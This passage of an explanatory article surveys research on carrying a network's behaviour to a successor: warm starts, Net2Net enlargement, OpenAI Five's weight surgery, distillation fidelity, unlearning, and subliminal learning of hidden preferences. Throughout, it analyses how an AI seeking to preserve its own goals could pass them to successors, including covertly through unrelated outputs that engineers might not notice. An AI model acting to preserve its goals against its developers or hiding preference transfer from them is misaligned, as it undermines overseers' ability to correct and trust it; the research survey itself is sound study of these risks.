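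The networks' internal activity followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, two copies fine-tuned on X-rays had a similarity of 0.82 in an early layer, while two freshly trained networks scored below 0.01. The fine-tuned copies were less similar to their source network, at 0.46. In the last layer measured, the similarity between a copy and its source fell to 0.05, about the same as between two freshly trained networks. The new task was very different from the old one, though, and milder fine-tuning might have changed less.

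Later work showed that fine-tuned copies don't always share a basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined many copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the initial weights of a small output layer. They fell into two basins with a barrier between them, and each basin corresponded to a different way of doing the task.

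Copies in the smaller basin relied on shared vocabulary, while those in the larger basin took sentence structure into account. A network that relies on shared vocabulary would tend to conclude that "the plumber called the engineer" follows from "the engineer called the plumber", since the words are the same. Both approaches work on most ordinary examples, so the team needed specially written sentences to tell them apart. It found a similar division in a task about whether two questions mean the same thing.

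This resembles the chests and keys problem, where training could not distinguish between two goals. Here one pretrained network led to both outcomes, depending on small random choices during fine-tuning. More training did not fix the copies that had settled on shared vocabulary. Those near the boundary sometimes moved toward the other basin, but those well inside their own basin became more firmly separated from it.

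The experiments by Kwok and colleagues fit both results. Pretrained networks tolerated weight changes orders of magnitude larger than random networks did, which helps explain why fine-tuned copies often stay close to each other. But the tolerance varied widely from task to task, and some language models became less stable with more pretraining. If the water company's AI fine-tuned two copies of itself for a new district, they would probably be more alike than two freshly trained networks, but one might still learn to look for leaks and the other for old pipes.

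### The cost of keeping old weights

An AI that wants to keep its goals has some reason to start from its present weights, though it may perform worse as a result. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied the warm start, in which training begins with the weights from an earlier run. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset until it stopped improving, then on all of it, and compared it with one trained on the full dataset from random weights.

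Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one did worse on new images. With plain gradient descent, it scored 51.7 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the fresh network. With Adam, the scores were 74.4 and 78.0 percent. On a harder dataset with a hundred categories, they were 35.0 and 41.4 percent, also with Adam. Even a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower the warm-started network's accuracy on new images. Logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single basin, was hardly affected.

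Ash and Adams found settings that removed the penalty, but with those settings a warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one, and its final weights had little correlation with its starting weights. So the warm-started networks that performed best had kept the least of their old weights. An AI that chose between such runs by test score would tend to discard what it meant to preserve.

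Their remedy, called "shrink and perturb", starts the next round of training from weights between the old ones and random ones. (In distillation, a student can likewise start partway to its teacher.) Each old weight θ becomes

λθ + p

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number. In a simple network with L layers, shrinking every weight by λ multiplies all the output scores by λ to the power L. The ranking of the outputs stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the scores shrink to about a fifth of their size, and a choice that the network gave 88 percent probability over one alternative falls to 61 percent.

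Lower confidence helps because a warm-started network has almost no error on the old examples, so the new ones dominate its training. Shrinking the weights makes old and new examples both produce sizable errors. In a test where images arrived a thousand at a time, multiplying the weights by λ = 0.6 and adding a little noise matched the accuracy of fresh training and took much less time.

The shrinking step doesn't harm goal preservation in the simplest networks, because the top choice for every input stays the same. The added noise can change choices, and the further training certainly can. Even if the final network is equally accurate, it may not make the same choices as before.

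The warm-start penalty also depends on the task. Ash and Adams found that old weights often help when the new dataset is small, as is usual in fine-tuning. Researchers now treat the penalty as one case of plasticity loss, in which long training makes a network less able to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested models of 5 million to 314 million weights on a series of languages. Continued training at first helped the models learn a further language but eventually made learning one harder. The decline came later and was milder in larger models.

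*FIRE* (2026) reports that a language model completely reset before a second phase of pretraining did worse than one that continued from its old weights, even though those weights had lost some plasticity. The gap narrowed as the first phase grew longer. The performance case for fresh training is therefore much weaker for language models than the early results on images would suggest.

### Enlarging a network without changing what it does

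An AI may want a larger network, but its old weights will not fit one. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to enlarge a network so that it initially gives exactly the same outputs as before.

One way to widen a layer is to copy one of its units, along with the unit's incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weight between the two. Suppose a unit has the value 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 12 to the next layer. After copying, two units each have the value 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, so together they still contribute 12. The contribution stays the same for every input because the copy always has the same value as the original.

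A network can be deepened by inserting a new layer that initially passes its input through unchanged. This works with units that leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative inputs into zero, because applying them twice has the same effect as applying them once. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that two older types of unit, sigmoid and tanh, lack this property.

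When Chen and colleagues widened an image classifier in this way and trained it further, it reached the same accuracy as a network of the same size trained from random weights, but sooner.

Enlarging a network in this way guarantees that the new network matches the old one on every possible input, including untested ones, so any pattern in the old network's choices is still there. Fresh training and fine-tuning offer no such guarantee. Enlargement is therefore an exception to Salib's argument that an AI must solve alignment before it can safely build a successor. The exception is limited because the enlarged network is no more capable than the old one until it trains further, and the guarantee ends when that training starts. Even before then, the match may be inexact. A copied unit and its original would keep receiving identical updates, so engineers have to add a little noise to make them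 learn different things, unless the training method already includes some randomness.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The largest published comparison of carried-over weights and a fresh start is in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a network called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. During the ten months of training, the developers kept changing the network's design and inputs, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules.

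The team did not have the resources to start again each time, so it developed methods, which it called surgery, for adapting the old weights to the new design. Where possible, these methods made the new network choose every action with the same probability as the old one, as in Net2Net. Some changes to the game allowed only an approximate match. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks. One change of game version came eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

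Afterward the team trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final design and the final version of the game. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day). Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

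Berner and colleagues concluded that their method of carrying weights over had left OpenAI Five less skilled than a fresh start could have made it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because Rerun had the final settings from its first day, while OpenAI Five had trained for months under designs that the team later abandoned. Rerun also depended on what the developers had learned from the longer project. They estimated that restarting after each of the twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months.

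The paper gives a little evidence about habits as well as skill. Early in training, OpenAI Five favored large group fights over gathering resources. Its play later became more like that of human experts, but it kept many of its early characteristics and still relied heavily on group fights when it was ahead. These habits may have survived repeated surgery and months of further training, or the reward, which changed little during the project, may have kept reinforcing them. Comparing its style of play with Rerun's might have separated these explanations, but the published comparison is of win rates.

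### Inheritance through data

A network trained from random weights can still resemble earlier networks if they influenced its training data. This could happen at the water company without anyone noticing. If the old AI mostly sent crews to old pipes, most leaks in the repair records would be in old pipes, and a new network trained on those records could learn the same preference.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes two ways this could happen with language models. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Developers often have a model solve problems, then add its successful answers and reasoning to the next model's training data. New models also learn from what people write online about earlier ones. A model trained on many descriptions of how Claude or ChatGPT behaves might come to behave the same way.

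One objection is that developers choose the answers because they are correct, and correct answers needn't carry any values. Forethought replies that a model's answers can pass its intentions or attitudes to another model even after developers filter out the obvious examples of them, as some experiments have found. It also draws on the idea that training a model to give certain answers teaches it to be the kind of character that would give them. If so, a model trained on a vast amount of an earlier model's reasoning would tend to acquire a similar character.

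Forethought is unsure how strong the effect is. It expects that developers could remove a specific, easily noticed behavior by adding opposing training data, but thinks broad attitudes and goals would be harder to change. It also says that later training may greatly weaken the influence of online descriptions. An AI that wanted its goals to survive could not rely on this effect to pass them on, because it could not choose which of its traits the new network would pick up.

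People can also keep behavior the same from one model to the next. Companies write documents that specify how their models should behave, and Forethought lists reasons companies may be slow to revise these documents. Many departments have to agree to a change, the existing rules have already been used in billions of conversations, and customers build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. The public may object if a model stops being politically impartial. If AI systems were designing their successors every few weeks, the people in charge might reuse the last model's rules because they had no time to write better ones.

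## Training a new network to copy the old one

A new network trained on the water company's repair records would pick up the old AI's habits only by accident. Distillation deliberately trains the new network, called the student, to copy the old one, called the teacher.

### The distillation loss

For each input, both networks give every possible output a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In the usual method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in 2015, training minimizes

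−τ² Σ p(s) log q(s)

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to output s. The number τ, called the temperature, divides all the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from fading at high temperatures. When τ is 1, the loss equals the KL divergence KL(p‖q) plus an amount that depends only on the teacher, so it is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

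A higher temperature puts more weight on options the teacher would rarely choose. Suppose the teacher gives one pipe a score of 4 and another a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98 and 2 percent. At a temperature of 4, they are 73 and 27 percent, so the student gets a stronger signal about the less likely pipe.

Trainers often add a second term that rewards the student for matching the correct answers in the data. This may make the student more accurate, but it trains the student to differ from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

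### Matching the teacher only on the training inputs

A student can reach the lowest possible loss on the training data and still behave differently from its teacher on other inputs. Suppose the teacher scores each pipe by its leak rate alone, while the student's score is a × age + b × leak rate. Suppose also that age and leak rate, suitably scaled, are equal for every pipe in the training records. Any student with a + b = 1 then gives each of those pipes the same score as the teacher.

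The starting weights determine which of these students training produces. Because the two inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent on the squared error changes a and b by the same amount. A student that starts with a = 0 and b = 0 ends with both at 0.5. One that starts with a = 0.8 and b = −0.2 ends with a = 1 and b = 0, so it ranks pipes by age alone. Although this student copied the teacher perfectly in training, crews following its rankings would go to the wrong places in a district where the old pipes are sound.

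In easy cases, a new network trained on enough of the old one's outputs becomes a close copy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a small network, the teacher, on only 200 images of handwritten digits, which left it about 85 percent accurate. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's outputs for up to 758,000 images of handwritten characters. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99 percent of test images. Since the teacher was wrong about 15 percent of the time, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

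### Fidelity and performance

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, including the teacher's mistakes, while performance is how well the student does the task. Engineers usually care about performance, and distillation can improve it even when the student matches its teacher poorly.

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers but new random weights. Most of the students did better than their teachers, and a few did slightly worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, one teacher misclassified 18.25 percent of the test images and its student 16.95 percent. Two small language models also did better than their teachers, but only when trained on the correct answers as well as the teacher's outputs.

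A student that outperforms its teacher has not copied it exactly. The error rates in the example above show only that the two networks gave different answers for between 1.3 and 35 percent of the test images. The figure would be 35 percent if they never misclassified the same image.

Furlanello and colleagues also trained students on scrambled versions of the teacher's outputs. They kept the probability of the teacher's first choice and randomly shuffled the other probabilities among the remaining categories. For all four network designs they tested, the students still beat their teachers, though by less than students trained on the real outputs. Distillation can improve a student even without information about how the teacher ranks the alternatives to its first choice.

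Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity by how often the teacher and student had the same first choice, and by the average KL divergence between their outputs. Two networks can agree often without either copying the other. If a teacher is right on 95 percent of the inputs, any network that is right on 75 percent must agree with it on at least 70 percent. The researchers therefore compared each student with another that had learned from a different teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. In those cases, most of the agreement came from both networks being right.

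### How close to the teacher a student must start

Copying a network was much harder with photographs than with digits. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 network into a student with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, the two agreed on fewer than 80 percent of test images. Adding 50,000 computer-generated images to the training set raised this agreement a little, but lowered the student's accuracy and made the teacher harder to match on the training images. Rotating, flipping and recoloring the images had a similar effect. The student matched its teacher on only about 60 percent of the training images, but agreed with it on more test images than it did with some milder changes.

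The team then studied a simpler case, using a smaller network called ResNet-20 and a student of the same design. They replaced one component that can make two networks with the same weights give different outputs. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of the training images. After 5,000 passes it agreed on 83 percent, but only about two points of the gain came after the first 1,000 passes. The Adam optimizer did worse than ordinary gradient descent.

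A perfect student was certainly possible, because a student with the teacher's weights would match it on every image. Training simply did not find those weights or any others that worked as well. Stanton and colleagues then moved the student's starting point toward the teacher by setting its initial weights to

λ × teacher + (1 − λ) × random

The student starts from random weights when λ = 0 and as an exact copy of the teacher when λ = 1. For values up to 0.25, the student ended in a different loss basin from the teacher and disagreed with it on many images. At 0.375 and higher values, the student ended in the teacher's basin and agreed with the teacher on nearly 100 percent of the training images.

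This is direct evidence of a threshold between fresh training and continued training. The teacher, data and training method stayed the same while the starting point moved gradually toward the teacher, yet the result changed suddenly. A student that started a quarter of the way to its teacher still became a poor copy, while one that started three-eighths of the way became an almost perfect one. The two basins also produced different outputs, so they did not hold the same function with its units reordered.

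Starting students from the teacher's initial weights, those it had before its own training, did not make them better copies. Over ten trials, these students agreed with their teachers on 77.1 percent of test images, compared with 77.2 percent for students that started from unrelated random weights, although their internal activity was slightly more like the teacher's. An AI that had saved only its random seed would therefore gain no fidelity by giving that seed to its student, and would need its trained weights instead.

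Some methods called self-distillation do start from the trained weights. Aslam, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Stochastic Teacher Representations Using Student-Guided Knowledge Distillation*, begin with λ = 1, so the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher. It would have nothing to learn from the teacher's ordinary outputs, so they switch off some of the teacher's units at random to vary its internal activity. The student learns from a filtered average of the results and from the correct answers. Although this method has both a teacher and a student, it is closer to fine-tuning than to training a new network.

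The threshold may differ for language models, or may not exist. ResNet-20 is too small to fit even the correct answers for all its training images, and its student saw the same images hundreds of times. A language model usually trains on far more varied data, and its teacher supplies probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every word. Stanton and colleagues also found imperfect copying in other networks. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, an identical student agreed with its teacher on 85.5 percent of test images. A small network that judged whether film reviews were favorable agreed with its teacher on 86.5 percent, though it had only two answers to choose from. But these networks were also classifiers, and the researchers tested the mixed starting weights only on ResNet-20.

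### Fidelity in language models

A later experiment suggests that small language models can be easier to copy. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) distilled models with 100 million and 300 million weights into students that had the same architecture but started from random weights. The KL divergence between teacher and student fell toward zero during training. So the failure to match a teacher even in training, which Stanton and colleagues found in image networks, is not universal.

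Most other measurements use students that are smaller than their teachers and have already learned language from other data. They show how well distillation works in practice, but are weaker evidence about what happens when an AI trains a new network of its own design.

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. After distillation, small students gave the same final answer as a teacher with 14 billion weights on up to 89.1 percent of the problems in one set of easy arithmetic and 94.5 percent in another. Both networks can usually solve such problems, so much of this agreement may not come from copying. Students that agreed more with their teachers tended to be less accurate on all six arithmetic tests, although the correlation was clearly different from zero on only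 two.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared the wording of the networks' reasoning. Distillation made the students' wording more like the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the students whose wording was most similar were no more accurate than the rest. A high test score is therefore a poor sign that a student has copied its teacher closely, as it is for image classifiers.

Another way to measure fidelity is to see whether a judge can tell the networks apart. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) wrote 5,000 prompts on subjects from coding to conflicting instructions and trained students on the teachers' written answers. Distillation raised the similarity in meaning between one student's answers and its teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862. A second language model then tried to pick out the teacher's answer from each pair. It was right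 about 66 percent of the time before distillation (an advantage over guessing of 0.158) and about 58 percent after it (an advantage of 0.081).

The remaining differences were most noticeable in style and format, on technical questions, and on prompts altered to test robustness. Hasan points out that two answers can mean nearly the same thing and still differ in important ways, as when a medical assistant gives the right advice but omits a warning. The test also used only one judge and one set of prompts, and a more capable judge might find more differences.

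Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so their records show more of how a student works. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student that learned from records of its work on software problems. The student used every type of action that the teacher used, but it shared far fewer of the teacher's tool signatures, which record in more detail how tools were used. The overlap was only 20.4 percent for successful attempts and 19.3 percent for failures. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure may help a student succeed, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for this. The student's choice of actions was also more predictable than the teacher's.

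Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found a similar narrowing. A language-model teacher can answer the same question in many ways, but trainers usually record only one answer per question. A student trained on these answers tends to vary its own answers less than the teacher does. Separate students of the same teacher still differ from one another, which Cui and Pei attribute partly to the random choice of recorded answers and partly to the students' initial weights. Averaging k teacher answers reduces the noise from that random choice in proportion to 1/k.

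The water company's AI might therefore make several copies of itself, each more predictable than the original, and find that they favored different pipes. Training the copies on more of its recorded answers would make them more alike, but would not remove the effect of their starting weights.

Few studies of distillation measure anything close to values. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) write that a student can predict text about as well as its teacher and still differ substantially from it in truthfulness and moral judgments. They suggest this happens because the training text contains few examples that bring out such behavior, and because a small student uses its limited capacity on more common patterns. If so, a larger student would remove only the second cause.

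To repair such students, the researchers used pairs of good and bad answers to calculate a small change to the weights. In students of GPT-2, an early language model, the change improved a measure of preference for ethical answers by 5 to 9 percent, while the models' ability to predict text changed by less than 2 percent. This supports the idea that values can change separately from performance. If so, they could presumably also deteriorate without a developer noticing.

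### Abilities that the copy leaves behind

A network can also have abilities that its outputs do not show. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability from a language model through further training, called unlearning. Existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little more training on the right examples brings it back. Lee and colleagues tested whether a distilled copy would still have the suppressed ability.

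The researchers trained one model on English and Korean, and another on English and all four operations of arithmetic. They then used three methods to suppress Korean in the first and multiplication and division in the second. One method trained the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all possible outputs when it received the unwanted material. In the arithmetic model, this reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 percent to about 1 percent, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 percent.

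The team then trained a student network to copy each suppressed model, its teacher. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights, and it trained on the teacher's outputs for the original training text, including the Korean or the multiplication problems. Finally, the team trained both teacher and student on the suppressed material for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and judged each network by the rate that restored the most ability.

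The teachers recovered the suppressed abilities quickly. The students took much longer, in some cases about as long as a model that had never seen the material. In arithmetic, the benefit was smaller for one suppression method, which had also done more damage to addition and subtraction.

Another experiment shows that the difference lies in the weights. Lee and colleagues trained a model on English alone, then used it to teach two students: the original model, which knew Korean, and a model that started from random weights. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. But with further training, the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The arithmetic models gave the same result. Two networks can behave almost identically in tests and still respond very differently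 to the same further training.

Lee and colleagues also tried starting points between the old weights and random ones. As in shrink and perturb, they multiplied the suppressed model's weights by 1 − α and added a little noise. They then distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy until the copy had recovered most of its performance. Larger values of α made the suppressed ability harder to restore but required more training. For Korean, this difficulty grew roughly in proportion to α and was noticeable at 0.2. For multiplication and division, it became substantial only from about 0.55.

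The effect was gradual for Korean, whereas ResNet-20 showed a threshold. Keeping 80 percent of the teacher's weights is well above what ResNet-20 needed to recover nearly all of its teacher's choices, yet at that level the Korean model had already lost some of its hidden ability. The experiments used different networks and measured different things, but together they suggest that a student can start close enough to its teacher to recover the teacher's visible behavior and still lose part of what the teacher did not show.

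Recovering the visible behavior also takes a lot of data. In the small models, α = 0.6 required roughly 20 to 35 percent as much text as the original training. For Gemma 2, a published model with about 2 billion weights, the team could train on only 0.015 percent as much. With α = 0.25, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55 to 49 percent. With α = 0.6, it fell to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

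For an AI trying to preserve its goals, these results mean a copy may keep the behavior that the distillation data brought out and lose dispositions that the data didn't bring out. Suppose the water company's AI would protect the hospital's supply in a severe drought, even if that meant more leaks elsewhere. If the records contain no drought, nothing in the distillation loss requires the student to do the same. Adding drought records might not be enough, since Lee and colleagues' students saw plenty of Korean. The teacher's outputs for the drought records would also have to reveal the preference.

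The same loss could benefit the developers, because distillation might remove an unwanted disposition that the old network had learned to hide. But Lee and colleagues tested only abilities, and goals may be harder to remove. A network can produce no Korean during an entire training run, but a goal that affects many everyday choices would leave traces in the outputs that the student copies. Some traits pass to a student even through outputs that seem unrelated to them.

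## How hidden preferences pass from one network to another

A student network can acquire a teacher's preference from outputs that have no obvious connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. At the water company, a new network trained only on the old AI's vehicle schedules might also start to favor old pipes. An AI trying to pass its goals to a successor could benefit from this effect, but an AI could also lose some of its own goals by training on another system's outputs.

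### Cats and numbers

The usual experiment starts with two copies of one language model. Researchers use a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's message) to tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. The second copy, the student, trains on the remaining answers without the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student to name its favorite animal.

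Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, using 25,800 number sequences. A student trained with rank-one LoRA named the cat 87 percent of the time, while one that trained all its weights did so 3 percent of the time. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but still brought the teacher's animal into stories and everyday advice. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the original experiment on the same model and confirmed the general result, although the size of the effect differed for some animals.

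### Why shared weights help

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On inputs unrelated to the teacher's new preference, its outputs change by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student still has the weights θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by the same amount. One gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by

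Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is again the learning rate. Multiplying the matching entries of the two changes and adding up the products shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. Therefore, if the teacher came to like cats through a small gradient step, the student's step will usually make the student like cats more too.

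Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have two weights, a and b, which start at zero. Each network's answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. The teacher learns to like cats by raising a to 1, which also raises its number answer to 1. The student then trains to give the same number answer, which raises both of its weights equally until each is 0.5. It now has half of the teacher's liking for cats, without having trained on any questions about animals. In a student that had developed differently, the liking for cats might be −a, and the same training would reduce it.

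*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes from similar reasoning that the two networks must start from the same weights, because otherwise the same preferences would not produce the same shifts in the numbers. Later experiments contradict the claim that this is strictly necessary. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the gradient argument covers only the student's first step. Later steps could take the student in a different direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

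Kitkana and Arora (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026) tested what happens over a whole training run. Their small network for classifying handwritten digits had 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher trained on the digit outputs alone, but its spare outputs also changed because both kinds depend on the same inner layers (an arrangement also analyzed in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). The student started from the teacher's initial weights and trained only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digits, it classified 55 percent of digits correctly on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

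At each step, the researchers compared the student's gradient with the one that would have improved its digit recognition. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78 percent of steps. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. But this small bias, repeated over about 300 steps, produced nearly all of the student's ability to recognize digits. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

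This student shared only the teacher's initial random weights. Stanton and colleagues found that sharing initial weights made no difference to how closely a student copied an image classifier. The digit teacher trained for five passes through its data, so it may have stayed closer to its starting point than the teachers in Stanton's study did.

### What the two networks need to share

Two language models can share their initial weights, the order of their training data, both or neither. Tang and colleagues compared these cases using versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They gave each teacher a favorite animal by fine-tuning it on fifty sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the animal's name. Each student then trained on 10,000 number sequences generated by a teacher. Control students trained on numbers from the same model before it was fine-tuned.

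The team did about 51,000 Pythia runs with many different training settings. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did for the same pair of models. For these students, they also measured the rise in probability over a control with the same settings. They repeated the experiment with models of about a billion weights from OLMo, another family of language models.

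| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
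| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 points | 50.2 points |
| Same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points | 13.5 points |
| Different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| **Across sizes and families** | | | |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
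| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain these shares. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the treated and control runs, the share stayed below 6 percent in at least 95 percent of shuffles for every row. A preference can therefore pass between networks with different initial weights, training data, sizes and designs, though usually much more weakly than between copies of the same trained model.

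The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, and each pair of models was judged against its own controls, so small differences between rows mean little. For a fairer comparison, the team averaged over all runs with matched training settings. When the animal was a dog, Pythia students gained 38 points more from a teacher built on their own model than from one that shared only their initial weights. They gained about 7 or 8 points more from a teacher that shared only their initial weights than from one that shared only the data order or neither. Sharing only the data order gave no clear benefit. In OLMo, sharing initial weights gave no detectable benefit.

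An AI trying to pass on a preference through this effect would therefore do best with a student that started from the AI's trained weights. Starting the student from the AI's original random seed would help much less, and perhaps not at all.

Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students got worse by a similar amount without acquiring the preference, so the damage itself did not create it. But engineers would probably stop such a run earlier or reject the resulting model. Training barely affected the language ability of the OLMo models, so the rises of 2 or 3 points between different OLMo models may be a better guide to ordinary distillation.

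Tang and colleagues also tested whether the frequencies of the numbers alone could pass on a preference. They measured how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then replaced every number in a new set of answers with an independent random draw at those frequencies. Between copies of the same model, these artificial sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-following models had found that shuffling the numbers among a teacher's answers removed most of the effect. Depending on the model, the preference can apparently be carried by the choice of numbers or by their arrangement.

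Passing on a preference and acquiring one were separate abilities. The team took saved versions of Pythia from different points in its initial training and used each as both teacher and student. The version from step 85,000 passed its preference to later versions more strongly than to a copy of itself, and it acquired preferences only weakly from most teachers. If an AI tested its outputs on a copy of itself and found no effect, those outputs might still be harmful to other networks.

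### Learning from the teacher's full probabilities

A student that trains on number sequences receives only the numbers the teacher chose. Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word at each point. These teachers had learned to prefer an animal by training on about 8,000 documents that mentioned its popularity in passing. The students continued ordinary passages of text, and the software left out any continuation that named an animal. Training minimized KL(q‖p), where q is the student's probability distribution and p is the teacher's.

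Every Pythia student with 160 million weights gave the animal a higher probability than its control did. Pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage over pairs that differed in initial weights, data order or both.

The likely reason is that the full probabilities show the preference much more directly. Suppose a passage breaks off after "the children saw a". A teacher that favors bears might give "bear" a probability of 2 percent, where an ordinary model gives 0.1 percent. Training then raises the student's probability for "bear", even if the passage continues with another word. This can work whatever the student's weights are, as long as the word has the same position in both vocabularies. With number sequences, the transfer depends on accidental links between numbers and animals, which vary from network to network.

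To test this, the team trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, then removed 43 words and word fragments that name animals. Without these words, a student built on the teacher's own model still acquired some of the preference, but much less. Almost none passed from a teacher with 160 million weights to a student with 410 million. These results fit the explanation, although related words such as "cub" may have remained.

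The pattern also held in larger models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the pairings, the student acquired more of the preference from a teacher built on the other model than from one built on its own.

The strength of the teacher's preference did not reliably predict how much of it the students would acquire. The teacher came to favor bears about equally whether its documents mentioned them near the beginning or near the end, but its students acquired far less of the preference when the mentions came near the beginning.

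If the water company's AI gave a successor its full probabilities for which pipe to repair next, a preference for old pipes would be part of the training signal. The successor could learn it even from a completely different starting point. Engineers could also detect it more easily than a preference passed through vehicle schedules, because they could inspect the probabilities for old pipes.

### A direction in the network's activity

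The gradient argument explains why the student should move toward the teacher, but not what changes inside the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to these activations to push the model toward some behavior, such as cheerfulness.

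The researchers calculated a teacher vector by averaging how the cat prompt changed the model's activations, and a student vector from how training on the numbers changed them. The two vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions as the student trained. Adding the student vector to the original model made it favor cats without any training. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its preference. When the researchers removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students hardly acquired the preference.

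This account may explain why some preferences don't pass on. Among 16 animals, students tended to acquire a preference for those whose vector strongly changed the original model's answers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor training on the numbers affected the answers. In another test, the teacher had a random steering vector instead of a prompt, and the student learned that vector too. A student may therefore always learn the vector, but show a new preference only if the vector already stands for something in the model.

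The account could also explain why copies of one model affect each other most. A vector for cats changes a model's answers about animals, but it also changes the numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. In one comparison, steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written when it had the same trait.

Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors don't account for the whole effect. Tang and colleagues also found that, in Pythia, the success of steering no longer predicted how much of the preference passed on once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

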